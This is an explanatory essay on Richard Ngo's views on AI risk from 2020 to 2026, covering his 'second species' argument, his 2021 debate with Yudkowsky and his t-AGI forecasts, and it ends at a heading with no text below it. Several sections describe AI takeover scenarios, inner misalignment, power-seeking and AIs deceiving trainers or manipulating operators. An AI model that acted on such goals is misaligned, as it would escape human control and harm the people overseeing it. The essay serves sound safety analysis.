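# Richard Ngo's changing views on AI risk and strategy, 2020 to 2026

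## Who is Richard Ngo, and what case for AI risk did he make in 2020?

Richard Ngo is an AI researcher and philosopher who writes about the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. He has worked at DeepMind in London and OpenAI in San Francisco, two of the leading AI companies, and has been independent since November 2024. His subjects are alignment (the problem of making an AI's goals and conduct match what people intend) and AI governance (the laws, institutions and company practices that shape how people build and use AI). He also created the Alignment Fundamentals curriculum, a widely used introduction to the field, according to the Foresight Institute biography *Richard Ngo*. He currently researches how "subagents" combine into larger agents, according to the profile *Richard Ngo* from MATS, a research training programme.

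Ngo studied computer science and philosophy at Oxford from 2014 to 2017, took a master's at Cambridge the following year, concentrating on machine learning, and joined DeepMind as a research engineer in October 2018, according to his career listing on The Org. There he worked with Jan Leike on early reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains an AI using people's judgements of its behaviour. He told Steve Hsu, the physicist who hosts the podcast *Manifold*, that the AIs were simple simulated robots that hopped about or found their way through mazes. DeepMind did little with language at the time, because its leaders believed intelligence needed data from a body acting in a world.

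Ngo had arrived expecting other people to have answers to basic questions, such as what AGI means and what the arguments for existential risk (the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future) rest on. They were more confused than he had expected. So he left to do a PhD at Cambridge in the philosophy of machine learning, a field he said barely existed. He wanted to study how closely the development of AI resembles the biological and cultural evolution of human intelligence. After a year, in 2021, he moved to OpenAI to work on governance and forecasting.

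### The report of September 2020

The evolutionary comparison runs throughout *AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020), the report that made Ngo well known. In it, he made the strongest case he could that AGI might threaten humanity's existence. He published it on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, on 28 September 2020, just after leaving DeepMind. The Org dates his departure to the same month, and in the closing section he mentions having recently moved from full-time technical safety research to the PhD. Since the report is roughly 15,000 words long, he presumably began it while still at DeepMind.

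In the preface to *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo explains that he wrote it because he was dissatisfied with the existing arguments for AI risk. He found the early ones less relevant to modern machine learning, and the recent ones brief and scattered. He had meant only to summarise other people's arguments, but as the text grew it became a statement of his own views. He had also come to think that examining the arguments was more valuable, and more neglected, than the technical work he had been doing.

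Ngo calls the core of the case the "second species" argument. People control the world to a greater extent than any other animal because intelligence lets them coordinate large societies and use advanced technology. If AIs become better than people at the tasks that maintain this control, and don't want to obey, humanity may end up as only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had called this the gorilla problem, after another ape whose fate now depends on us. To find out where the argument might fail, Ngo broke it into four premises. Unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it, he claimed, there is a significant chance that:

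1. we will build AIs much more intelligent than humans;
2. those AIs will be autonomous agents pursuing large-scale goals;
3. their goals will conflict with ours;
4. they will gain control of humanity's future.

### More intelligent than people

Ngo follows Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, in defining intelligence as the ability to do well on a broad range of cognitive tasks. He describes two ways a machine might gain that ability. Engineers can optimise a system separately for each task, much as people had to design a separate device for each use of electricity. Or they can build a system that learns general skills and applies them to unfamiliar tasks, as humans do when they run companies, even though their ancestors didn't evolve to do so.

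Ngo thought that training AI systems separately for each task could go a long way where data is plentiful, perhaps through most of the work in medicine and law. He thought a chief executive's job would be harder to learn this way, because each decision depends on the state of the company and the wider world, and there are very few chief executives to learn from when a learning algorithm may need billions of attempts. He therefore expected that the first systems able to do such jobs would be ones that learn general skills and apply them to new tasks. His evidence was GPT-2 and GPT-3, the OpenAI language models of 2019 and 2020. GPT-2 was trained only to predict the next word, yet it did well on language tasks for which it had no specific training.

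Ngo defined an AGI as a system that generalises well enough to match people on a wide range of tasks, including those with little data. A superintelligence would outdo all of humanity working together, if people had no help from other advanced AI. He saw no barrier in principle to building one. Transistors pass signals about four million times faster than neurons, a neural network can be far larger than a brain, and evolution has had little time to select for skills like mathematics. He was unsure whether human intelligence had needed some peculiar feature of our past, such as a social arms race among our ancestors, but he thought developers could recreate most such conditions in training. He left open how long superintelligence would take to build.

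More computing power, better algorithms and better data would help human-level AI become superintelligent, just as they improve AI now. Ngo added three processes that depend on AIs interacting with one another. One is copying. Training an AGI costs much more than running it, so its owner could soon have many copies, which could divide a hard problem among themselves. He thought such a "collective AGI" was the most likely form of superintelligence. Another is cultural learning, in which AIs would pass on discoveries to each other, as people have done throughout the rise of civilisation, and perhaps do it much better than we can.

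Ngo also discussed recursive improvement, in which AIs do the research that produces better AIs, which then do the next round of research. He thought an AGI would more plausibly improve itself by redesigning its architecture or training and then training again, which a shortage of computing power could slow down. Older discussions had mostly imagined a single AI rewriting its own source code. Ngo thought this was a poor picture of a neural network, because nearly all of a network's ability comes from training. An AGI that edited its network directly would be like a surgeon operating on a brain to make the patient cleverer.

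Retraining would also give the AGI an alignment problem of its own, because it would need to trust that its goals would survive. Ngo found this somewhat reassuring, since the rest of the world might solve the problem first. But the reassurance is weak, because a capable AGI will solve the problem quickly if it is easy, and human researchers have little reason to expect to solve it first if it is hard even for an AGI.

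### Agents with large-scale goals

Great intelligence alone doesn't make a machine dangerous in the way Ngo's argument requires. He distinguished between AIs that seek power as a means to another goal, AIs that want power for its own sake, and AIs that gain power because people hand it over. Most of the debate had been about the first kind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that almost any final goal gives an agent reason to preserve itself, gather resources and improve its own abilities, a claim he called instrumental convergence. Ngo objected that this applies only to an agent whose goals are large enough in scale for those things to help, and which will follow the reasoning to extreme conclusions.

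He found the available theories of agency of little use for predicting whether AGIs would be like that. Economists and decision theorists describe an agent as something that maximises a utility function, a numerical score over outcomes. But practically any behaviour maximises some utility function, so the description rules out almost nothing. Ngo proposed looking instead at six abilities, each a matter of degree:

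- self-awareness, in the sense of understanding that it is part of the world and affects it;
- planning, over many possible courses of action, including long ones;
- consequentialism, here meaning that it picks plans by their outcomes;
- scale, or sensitivity to effects that are distant in space or time;
- coherence, so that the whole system works towards one plan;
- flexibility in changing the plan when circumstances change.

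A system can have a lot of one trait and little of another. A GPS navigator that reroutes drivers around traffic is slightly consequentialist. Ngo suggested that a very advanced language model might answer questions that no human can and still have none of the six traits, because intelligence doesn't automatically produce agency and training has to select for it. He cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard are often easy for machines, and vice versa. An AI that does scientific research might therefore be easier to build than one that wants things, even though wanting is older and more basic in humans.

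He thought two pressures worked against this. Training in open-ended environments rewards agents that plan far ahead, and customers will pay more for an AI that can work out for itself how to reach a goal. He also expected small goals learned in training to grow in scale. Humans evolved in small groups and weren't selected to care about distant centuries, yet some now try to change the whole world for generations to come. Developers would also encourage larger goals deliberately, since an AI that runs a company has to plan years ahead.

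One reader of *AGI safety from first principles* asked why Ngo had not discussed a classic example in which an AI with the modest goal of settling the Riemann hypothesis, a famous question about prime numbers, seizes the world's resources to do the calculation. The example suggests that even a narrow goal gives a system reason to seek influence. Ngo replied that it skips the important step of explaining what it means to "give an AI a goal". If developers reward an AI for solving maths problems in a setting where all it can do is think about them, it may learn to solve them by any means possible or only by thinking, and the reward alone doesn't determine which. A person who wants a coffee could order ten to be surer of getting one, but hardly anybody frames the goal as maximising the probability of coffee. Ngo wrote that some people don't frame any of their goals that way, and that an AI might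 not either.

The reader wasn't fully satisfied and pointed out that nobody trained humans to launch rockets either. Ngo granted that "large-scale" was perhaps a bad label, because he was partly referring to how an agent thinks about its goal. So his second premise depends heavily on commercial demand for long-range agents, since by his own account a goal like managing one factory would more naturally stay within ordinary bounds.

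Another commenter thought the six abilities reintroduced something Ngo had criticised in other theories, because an agent that ranks plans needs some objective to rank them by. Ngo answered that his version requires only that the system represent the value of its choices, not that it contain an explicit objective. He admitted he didn't know how much of an improvement that was.

### Goals that conflict with ours

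Ngo defined an aligned AI as one that tries to do what its human operator wants. He chose this narrow definition because broader ones, which require an aligned AI to act on the right values for everyone, mix a technical problem with ethical and political ones. Two years later, Daniel Filan asked him for plain definitions in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, an episode of Filan's podcast. Ngo said that "aligned" roughly means obedient and "misaligned" roughly means power-seeking.

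Ngo pictured a misaligned AGI that understands what people want, unlike a literal-minded genie that misreads a request, but doesn't care because training gave it other motives. Developers train an AI with an objective function, a formula that scores its behaviour. Ngo thought of this function as a tool that shapes the AI's motives, often imprecisely, rather than as a statement of its goal. Human desires are complicated and good behaviour is hard to recognise, so the function may reward the wrong thing.

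An AI trained on a good score can still learn the wrong goal, a failure researchers call inner misalignment. If gathering resources helps with many tasks, an AI may come to value resources for their own sake. Ngo thought the likelihood depended on whether such subgoals were present during training and how complex they were compared with the intended objective. An AI that wants to help and an AI that wants influence may behave alike until the influence is within reach, so developers would struggle to find training data that separates the two motives. Inspecting the network's inner workings might reveal the difference, but Ngo expected that to be hard.

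He worried that all this relied too much on anthropomorphism, but he didn't see how to avoid it. People expect AGI to matter so much because of the example of human history, and humans succeeded through a drive to survive and thrive as well as through intelligence.

### How control could pass to AIs

Ngo considered two routes to disaster. In the first, a single AGI improves very fast, makes technological breakthroughs that nobody can match, and takes over. This scenario is associated with Bostrom and with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk whom Ngo debated in 2021. The second, described by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is slower. People entrust companies and institutions to many AIs, which gain influence inside the existing economy and political system until people can no longer take the power back. This requires no master plan, and Ngo observed that humans took over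 the planet in much the same way, through many individuals each extending their own reach a little.

Whether misaligned AIs would succeed depended, he thought, on four things:

- The speed of AI development. A slow transition gives people time to notice failures and respond, while a fast one favours whichever AI is ahead.
- The transparency of AI systems. If people can tell what an AI is thinking or aiming at, they can catch a bad motive before it does harm.
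- Constraints on deployment. An AGI on secure hardware with a few supervised users has fewer openings than one that anybody can copy and put to any task.
- Human coordination, political and economic. Rivals who fear losing a race will skimp on the other precautions.

Ngo hoped that careful deployment of transparent systems would keep people in control long enough to build aligned AGIs that were better than humans at safety and governance research and could help with what came after. He was not confident that governments would act in time. He told Filan that the world had taken decades to take global warming seriously and months or years to adjust to the coronavirus, while the run-up to AGI might be shorter than that. In the same conversation, he said that about half of his worry was about alignment, a quarter was about alignment-related governance failures, and a quarter was about misuse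 and conflicts that the technology might set off.

### How sure he was

At the end of *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo ranked his premises by confidence, judging each on the assumption that the earlier premises in the argument were true. He was most confident that people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, then that such AIs would gain control if they were misaligned agents, and then that their goals would be misaligned. He was least confident that AGIs would be agents with large-scale goals, whereas many earlier arguments had simply assumed an agent with a goal.

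Ngo thought the problem deserved attention despite the doubts. He borrowed an analogy from Russell, asking readers to imagine a message from space announcing that aliens will land sometime in the next century. People might question whether the message is genuine or the aliens hostile, and still agree that humanity should prepare. But he warned against using this to argue that AI safety would remain a top priority even if the chance of catastrophe were far below 1%. He wrote that most safety researchers put the chance much higher, and that if it really were that low, the field's concepts probably contained some basic confusion that needed clearing up before anyone could make AI safer.

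Ngo was less convinced by arguments about dangers that don't involve an AI takeover. AI might shift the balance between attack and defence in cybersecurity, or concentrate economic power among fewer people, and he thought people should try to limit such harms. But hardly anyone had studied how structural changes like these could do lasting damage, and he was inclined to give the arguments little credence until someone did.

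## What did he and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree about, and where does he stand now?

In September 2021, a year after publishing his report, Ngo spent several evenings arguing with Eliezer Yudkowsky over text chat. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small research organisation in Berkeley, which hosted the debate. His colleague Nate Soares moderated it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu reject Yudkowsky's conclusions and run a company he would like to stop, but their paper *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) calls him the AI safety community's central figure.

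Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed that aligning an arbitrarily capable AI looks very difficult. Ngo doubted that people would have to do it unaided, because he expected AIs to be doing most of the research at some point. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to do that research would already be dangerous. He later asked readers not to present any one of his replies as his main argument, since he chooses his arguments to address whatever the other person is stuck on.

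### Do useful abilities bring dangerous ones?

Much of the debate was about "consequentialist" reasoning, the search for actions that bring about a chosen outcome. Yudkowsky argued that a hard problem contains many smaller ones, and that training would probably find general patterns of reasoning that work on all of them before it found a separate trick for each. An AI that was very good at science would then be close to one that was very good at outmanoeuvring people. He compared this to training an AI to drive red cars, which also gives it nearly everything it needs to drive blue ones. He also pointed to humans, who evolved by getting better at chipping handaxes and scheming against each other, and later used the same brains to design cars and build nuclear power plants.

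Ngo thought human history was a misleading guide to how AI would develop. People evolved in a harsh world where gaining power over the tribe was an advantage. The genome also carries little knowledge, so children have to relearn what their parents knew, which favours flexible learners who pursue goals. An AI trained on mathematics faces neither pressure. He argued that GPT-3 could already reason about many subjects while having hardly any goals. Yudkowsky answered that GPT-3 had memorised a huge number of shallow patterns, and he suspected that enlarging such systems would not be enough to reach AGI.

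Each man thought ignorance was biasing the other. Yudkowsky said that people who don't know what two abilities have in common will imagine them to be more separable than they are. Ngo replied that people who don't know how abilities work also lump distinct ones together, and Yudkowsky agreed that this happens.

They came closest to agreeing about mathematics. Yudkowsky said his view didn't rule out a superhuman theorem-prover with no wider goals, and that if a machine-checkable proof could save the world, he would work on that at once. AI that does science worried him more, because science involves forming hypotheses about the real world and planning experiments to learn more about it. Ngo saw a continuum, on which analysing data from a particle collider is a long way from steering a body through the world. Yudkowsky granted that an AI that only analysed other people's data might be safer,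 but couldn't think of anything it could do that would save the world.

Ngo also imagined an AI trained on experiments lasting hours or days, which reasons well but loses track of what it is doing when it runs for a month. He expected it to lack long-term memory because training had never rewarded that ability. Yudkowsky thought such limits were worth trying but unreliable. He cited Transformer-XL, a language model whose attention span grew from about 380 tokens (pieces of text) in training to about 4,000 in use.

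Ngo set out his case on 25 September, in a document published as *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*. He began with "grand challenges" such as chess, which AIs had mastered with far less generality than people had expected them to need. If that pattern continues, AIs might do valuable research well before they can take over. The pattern is reasonable evidence for this, but chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, and Yudkowsky was worried about problems that have neither. In 2026 AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics without anything like a takeover. That fits Ngo's expectations, but mathematics was the field where Yudkowsky had conceded the most.

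### Could training make an AI obedient?

Ngo suggested that an AI might have obedience as its rough goal just as easily as it might want to maximise paperclips. He thought enough training data rewarding obedience could make the drive to obey about as strong as the human survival instinct. He acknowledged that people sometimes override that instinct, but thought a drive that strong would be a good start.

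Yudkowsky asked whether Ngo meant as strong as the human instinct to maximise one's genetic descendants, which people plainly don't have. Evolution selected for reproductive success but produced creatures who want other things that used to lead to it. Yudkowsky expected AI training to go wrong in the same way. Ngo replied that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could hardly have made them want it.

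Yudkowsky added that a goal about outcomes can be simple even when achieving it takes complicated behaviour, whereas a rulebook needs a separate instruction for every situation that might arise. Ngo accepted this about detailed rules and admitted he had stated his claim too generally, but he still didn't see why a high-level goal like obedience should be less natural than a goal about outcomes. At the end of the series, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022) returned to the question and discussed why an AI's abilities might carry over to new situations more readily than its good behaviour.

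### A planner for imaginary situations

On 8 September Ngo proposed an example to separate reasoning about consequences from wanting them. In it, an AI receives a description of a hypothetical situation and a goal, and writes a plan for getting from one to the other. The situation might be a laboratory that doesn't exist, whose staff want to build a molecular machine.

To write a good plan, the AI must predict what each step would do and discard the steps that would fail. Ngo wrote afterwards that being a consequentialist requires both having problem-solving skills and using them to choose actions that achieve one's goals. The AI has these skills but doesn't use them to pursue anything.

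Yudkowsky agreed that the idea was coherent and that such a system might be somewhat safer. But he objected that training on hypothetical cases might not produce an AI that cares only about them. A plan that would kill or manipulate the imaginary staff might also harm the real people who read it. And the planner could become dangerous without any internal change if someone entered a description of the real world and carried out the answer.

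Yudkowsky described a malfunctioning time machine to show why he located the danger in the search. The machine has no mind or desires, but it produces whatever output will lead to more paperclips. If killing its operators would lead to more paperclips, its outputs will kill them, because the connection between those actions and paperclips is a fact about the world. Any sufficiently powerful search for ways to make paperclips will find the same fact.

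Ngo suggested restricting the planner to short, high-level plans, and asked whether training could make it spend 99% of its effort on the problem and only 1% on manipulating its readers. Yudkowsky replied that an AI designing nanotechnology is lethal if it spends 1% of its time on how to kill the operators. He also doubted that short plans would be safer. He said he could write a perfectly safe program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!", but it would be safe because no difficult thinking had gone into it. A short plan that was hard to find would still require a powerful search.

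Shah (2022), an alignment researcher who summarised the debate in his newsletter, describes the disagreement in much the same way. In his account, Yudkowsky argues that plans with a very large impact require consequentialist reasoning, and that selecting AIs for impressive results doesn't determine what goals their plans will serve. Shah treats the planner as one of several separate proposals from Ngo, so Ngo's case doesn't depend on it alone.

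Yudkowsky admits that the planner differs from an agent, but the difference probably won't give much protection for long. Ngo himself argued in 2020 that customers would pay more for AIs that act, and developers now routinely connect language models to browsers, email and code.

### Would progress be abrupt?

In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that AI could improve very fast once it passed the human level, partly by improving itself. Ngo thought Yudkowsky had trusted one very high-level abstraction too much, the same mistake Ngo saw in his views on consequentialism. Ngo began with this criticism when they next met. He thought repeated self-improvement might be a powerful idea, but he expected AI to advance a long way by ordinary means before it took over its own development.

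Yudkowsky said this might be what failing to grasp an abstraction feels like from the inside. He conceded that AI abilities had grown a great deal without self-improvement, which had surprised him. When he and Ngo discussed GPT-3 again in a later session, Yudkowsky accepted it as some evidence for a rival view close to Paul Christiano's, which expects a more gradual transition. He still expected less than five years between roughly human-level AGI and AGI that could destroy the world if somebody ran it on more hardware.

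The jump from apes to humans was one reason to expect a sudden change. In his September document, Ngo attributed much of that jump's speed to culture and argued that AI needn't make a similar one. Once people could learn from one another, they accumulated knowledge over generations. Language models learn from that knowledge from the start.

The evidence since then doesn't settle which of the two views is right. In the discussion of *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, one commenter judged Christiano's predictions somewhat better than Yudkowsky's. Christiano appears to have lost a bet about AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the commenter reported that Christiano now gives only a 40% chance to a slow transition as he defines it.

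### A drastic act or ordinary politics

Yudkowsky expected that, at best, a few groups would have AGI for between three months and two years before too many others had it. He thought someone would have to use that period for a "pivotal act", a drastic step that stops anyone else from building a catastrophic AI. His example was releasing self-replicating nanomachines that melt all the world's GPUs, the chips AI runs on. He said he didn't plan to do this and used it only to show how much power the real act would need.

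One alternative Ngo suggested was for AI to "make progress on alignment faster than humans can". Yudkowsky thought this even more dangerous than nanotechnology, since the AI would have to write AI code and understand human psychology in detail. Ngo also suggested that AI could monitor every AGI project closely enough for the United States and China to work together without either fearing that the other was secretly racing, or that it might produce strong enough evidence of the danger to make world leaders slow things down. Yudkowsky replied that countries would never accept enough monitoring, and that an AI able to persuade leaders that strongly would be practising superhuman manipulation.

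Ngo objected that the idea of a pivotal act "builds in doom by default". He expected the first AGIs to create great wealth and scientific advances, and governments to take the subject much more seriously as a result. He didn't press the point because geopolitics wasn't his expertise and he found it sensitive to discuss in public. According to MIRI, he later took part in a session on coordination between the United States and China. But in the September exchanges, neither man gave a detailed account of how governments would behave, so they tested this part of their disagreement least.

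### Restating the problem

In 2022 Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann wrote *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, which made the case for AI risk in terms familiar to machine learning researchers. They argued that an AI that understands how people are training it could learn to behave deceptively for higher reward. It could also acquire goals of its own that persist in situations unlike its training, and seek power to achieve them. The paper gave a more concrete account of the step in the argument that Ngo had trusted least in 2020, from a capable AI to one with large-scale goals. A conference chair rejected it as too speculative, although the reviewers liked it. Another conference, ICLR, accepted a later version.

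In 2024 Ngo went back to Yudkowsky's argument and tried to rebuild it in a form that made sense to him. *A simple case for extreme inner misalignment* starts from the idea that a more intelligent mind compresses what it knows into fewer, simpler concepts. If it also compresses its goals, it might end up wanting something very simple and of no value to people. Ngo presented this as an interpretation of Yudkowsky, without endorsing it. The step from beliefs to goals is weak, because simplifying a theory of the world makes it more useful, but it isn't obvious why an agent would want to simplify its goals.

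### Minds as coalitions

Ngo now describes his research as agent foundations, the theoretical study of what goals, agents and rational choice are. Yudkowsky helped create that field, but Ngo disagrees with him about what an agent is.

In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky explained coherence with an example. Someone trades five apples for an item, then the item for two oranges, then the oranges for four apples. They have lost an apple and gained nothing. Training that penalises such losses pushes the parts of a mind to work together, until the mind behaves roughly as if it were maximising a single utility function.

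Ngo told Hsu that he thinks of intelligent agents in general as made up of subagents, which model different parts of the world, have their own goals and form alliances. For example, he sees putting off going to bed as the result of a conflict between subagents. He doesn't think existing game theory can describe such agents, because it has no good way to handle players whose goals change, or the commitments that bind players into a larger agent. In *Towards a scale-free theory of intelligent agency* (2025), he looked for principles that would apply at every level, from the parts of a mind to a whole society.

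One of Ngo's rough models treats an agent as a market. Traders inside the agent bet on beliefs, bid to control actions, vote on values, and can merge with each other. Those who predict or act well earn more, which gives them more say over the agent's values. Ngo describes the model as messy and hacky, but better than nothing.

He hopes the theory will eventually make predictions about AI. When two groups with fairly similar interests come into conflict, they often move apart until each opposes things just because the other wants them, as he thinks Republicans and Democrats do. He suspects something similar happens inside AI systems. Researchers have noticed that training a model towards one set of values can make the opposite set easier to bring out. They call this the Waluigi effect, after a villainous double in Nintendo's games. Ngo suggests the opposing personas could be subagents that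 conflict has driven apart.

He calls this "a loose analogy", and so far it is only that. Alternatively, a model that has learned what honesty is must also represent dishonesty, so a small push might bring out the opposite trait without any struggle between parts. To support Ngo's explanation, researchers would have to identify the subagents independently and show that more conflict between them produces more extreme opposites. Ngo works on the theory and hopes that people who study the insides of neural networks can use it to decide what to look for.

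### Where he stands now

In the 2026 interview with Hsu and his colleagues, Ngo was much more sympathetic to Yudkowsky than to people who see caution as an obstacle to utopia. He said there was a "very solid core argument" for being careful when building things smarter than ourselves, and that critics keep retreating from one weak objection to another. He finds the argument strong enough to want to spend his career on the problem, but too abstract to support Yudkowsky's confidence in disaster. He thinks that if researchers could make it precise enough to prove things about, they would know which goals were dangerous and why, and would be most of the way to building safe ones.

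Ngo partly blames Yudkowsky's Bayesian method. A Bayesian gives each hypothesis a probability and adjusts it according to how well the hypothesis predicted the evidence. If an observation was three times as likely under one hypothesis as under its rival, the odds in favour of the first hypothesis triple. But this calculation can't produce a hypothesis nobody has thought of. Ngo believes finding the right hypotheses is the hard part, and that Yudkowsky acts too much as though he already has them. Ngo had set out his wider objections in the essay *Why I'm not a Bayesian* (2024).

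In Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Hanson, for example, Hanson expected AI to need separate training for many different domains, while Yudkowsky expected general ability to need a more complex design than GPT-3 had. Yudkowsky was closer, as he pointed out to Ngo, but carefully weighing those two positions would not have led anyone to the idea of GPT-3.

Ngo has also suggested thinking about AI from several perspectives at once, without letting the one with the most confident conclusions overrule the rest. From an economist's perspective, for instance, the argument for doom might remain unconvincing until it makes sense in economic terms. One reader objected that most disciplines don't address humanity's long-term future, just as most don't address what happens to metal in a microwave, and that this isn't evidence of safety.

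Yudkowsky's best reply is that an abstract argument can justify great confidence. Physicists don't need to study the gears of a perpetual motion machine to know that it won't work, and he told Ngo that arguing about alignment often felt like talking people out of one such machine and then watching them design another. Unknown hypotheses also don't help AI developers much, because they can't know how to give an AI good goals if nobody yet understands how its goals form. Yudkowsky accepted that the future might surprise everyone, and called this the last hope, but he thought it reckless to rely on any particular surprise. He also made his forecast conditional on what people do, repeatedly correcting Ngo's summaries to say that humanity would fail "on our current trajectory". *The Problem*, a more recent statement of the case, likewise holds that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could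 avert catastrophe.

The comparison with perpetual motion would be more convincing if the theory had a comparable record. Engineers have tested the laws of thermodynamics on many real machines, but nobody has tested a theory of superintelligent goals on a superintelligence. This lack of testing is a good reason to doubt that disaster is nearly certain, but it gives a company no reason to think its own superintelligence would be safe.

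## How soon does he expect transformative AI, and how have his forecasts fared?

Timing has never been central to Ngo's case. When Filan asked him in 2022 when AGI would arrive, he said he had no strong view and mostly deferred to a report by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He recalled that the report gave a 50% chance of AGI by about 2045 or 2050, and he wanted to spread his own probabilities widely around that date.

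Historical examples seemed to Ngo to cancel out. About two years before they flew, the Wright brothers thought powered flight was 50 years away. But people half a century ago expected far more from rockets and nuclear power than they got, because they saw a plausible route but not the obstacles. He doubted, however, that AGI needed a new paradigm, since neural networks had kept improving for some 70 years with more computing power and relatively few big changes to the algorithms. He expected a noticeable ramp-up before AGI, but couldn't say whether it would last more than a couple of years.

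### Measuring AI by the length of a task

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, a post from 2023, Ngo proposed treating AGI as a spectrum. A "t-AGI" is a system that outperforms most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each one. Only the humans are on the clock, and the AI can take as long as it likes. Some of his examples:

- 1 second: recognise the objects in a picture, or tell whether a sentence is grammatical.
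- 1 minute: answer questions about a short passage, or blur an image in Photoshop.
- 1 hour: sit an exam, diagnose a patient or write a short article.
- 1 day: negotiate a business deal, review a scientific paper or develop a new app.
- 1 month: carry out a medium-term plan such as founding a startup, or write an operating system.
- 1 year: basically everything, because people can usually split longer projects into parts.

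He adds a number of people, n, to describe systems beyond the human level. A (t, n)-AGI beats any group of n humans working together for time t. He usually pictures superintelligence as a system that outdoes all of humanity working together, which in these terms is a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI.

He chose time as the measure because he thinks staying coherent over long periods is very hard, even for humans. The longer a language model works on a task, the less its situation resembles those in its training. Training on long tasks also takes more time and computing power, so developers can't gather as much data.

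One commenter, who had helped to design a new type of lidar (a sensor that measures distance with lasers), thought the length of a task mattered less than what it involves. Summarising a 10,000-page book might take someone a month, and AI might manage it soon. A month of original lidar research involves building up a web of new concepts, which the commenter thought language models would never do without new algorithms. Ngo agreed that AI wouldn't master all month-long tasks at once, but expected it to master them closer together than people would otherwise think. That expectation has since become the most doubtful part of his framework.

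In 2023 Ngo judged existing systems to be 1-second AGIs, close to 1-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from 1-hour AGIs. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who now leads the AI Futures Project, asked him about tasks lasting several days. Ngo's "very haphazard" guess was that systems would be coherent over multiple days in six or seven years, or about 2029 or 2030, assuming that the time span grew tenfold every 18 months. He said more careful study might persuade him to halve or double the 18 months.

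Kokotajlo expected t to grow slowly at first and then accelerate. He expected the skills AIs learned on half-hour tasks to carry over to longer ones, and AIs with those skills to speed up AI research. He thought nearly everything Ngo had placed beyond 2025 would be possible by the end of 2027, except perhaps manual labour.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has since estimated something similar, the length of task (in human working time) that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate. According to Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, that length doubled about every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. Ngo's haphazard guess implies a doubling every 165 days, which is about right, though the acceleration fits Kokotajlo's prediction better. But METR's tasks are mostly software, and succeeding at half of them is a much lower bar than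 beating most experts at most cognitive work.

### The forecasts for the end of 2025

The 2023 post also listed things Ngo thought neural networks would more likely than not be able to do by the end of 2025, and some at which the best humans would still be better. He personally expected most of the advances within two years, but added nine months because other people would judge them differently. One commenter later urged him to revisit the list in the light of METR's work, but he doesn't appear to have published a scorecard. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports these verdicts:

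| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI has human-level awareness of what it is and how its actions affect the world | Unclear | Models could describe themselves and sometimes noticed tests, but researchers have no agreed human benchmark |
| AI writes better real-world plans than any one human, across many fields | Unclear | Settling it would take a broad contest, such as business plans against individual consultants |
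| AI reviews papers better than most peer reviewers | Unclear | Reviewers disagree about what a good review is |
| AI designs, codes and distributes whole apps, except the most complex | Met | Coding agents could build and publish simple apps from a description |
| AI beats any human at any ten-minute office computer task | Missed | Leading models still failed at ordinary tasks that people could do |
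| AI writes award-winning stories and publishable 50,000-word books | Unclear | Much depends on the prize, the publisher and how much a person helped |
| AI generates coherent five-minute films | Missed | Leading video models made clips lasting seconds, which people joined together |
| AI passes the 2023 tests of autonomous replication | Unclear | Testers moved on to other tasks |
| 5% of US adults report repeated romantic or sexual chats with AI, and 1% a strong attachment | Probably met for the chats | Surveys found such chats to be common, but asked about attachment in different ways |
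| AIs cooperate on complex tasks without training to do so | Unclear | Agents did work together, but developers rarely disclose all their training |
| Humans remain better at novels | Met | Long fiction was still a weak point for AI |
| Humans remain better at pursuing a plan over several days | Met | In August 2025 AIs had yet to reach even eight hours on METR's measure |
| Humans remain better at scientific breakthroughs, though AI has proved at least one new theorem | Met | AI had proved some new results, but people still led |
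| Humans remain better at manual labour | Met | Robots still lagged well behind people |

Ngo's two clear misses both came from expecting too much of AI, and all four of his forecasts about what humans would still do better held up. One of those four stopped being true soon afterwards, because in 2026 AI proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. Robots have progressed more slowly. In late November 2026, the AI researcher Ege Erdil predicted that they would fold laundry at roughly human speed only in the following year, in a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

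Many of the verdicts are unclear partly because of how Ngo worded his forecasts. He had to add several clarifications to his forecast that AI would "beat any human" at planning after readers objected, and it would still be hard to test.

### How his expectations moved

In the April 2026 interview with Hsu, Ngo said that AI seemed to be moving very fast around the release of GPT-4 and the first reasoning models (which work through a problem step by step before answering). He began to talk about things being "pretty crazy within a decade". He now thinks that robustness and autonomy are taking longer than people expected. For example, someone who runs a company has to act sensibly for months or years while clever people try to cheat them out of their money. He expects t-AGI to rise gradually over the next 10 to 15 years.

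Ngo doesn't attribute the delay to a single missing capability. Hsu raised continual learning, the ability to keep learning while in use, which today's models mostly lack. Ngo expected developers to find clumsy workarounds that gradually became more principled, with no clear moment when they solved the problem. He suggested that a day's worth of memory might help a lot, since people seem to do much of their own rewiring at night. He also wouldn't be surprised if bigger models suddenly became robust, but he saw no particular reason to expect that from the next tenfold increase in computing power.

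Ngo also thinks people's views on timing depend partly on whether they want to identify as "doomers" or "dreamers". He said much of the change in his own thinking had come from worrying less about whether a belief would make him seem weird.

### Why he distrusts single numbers

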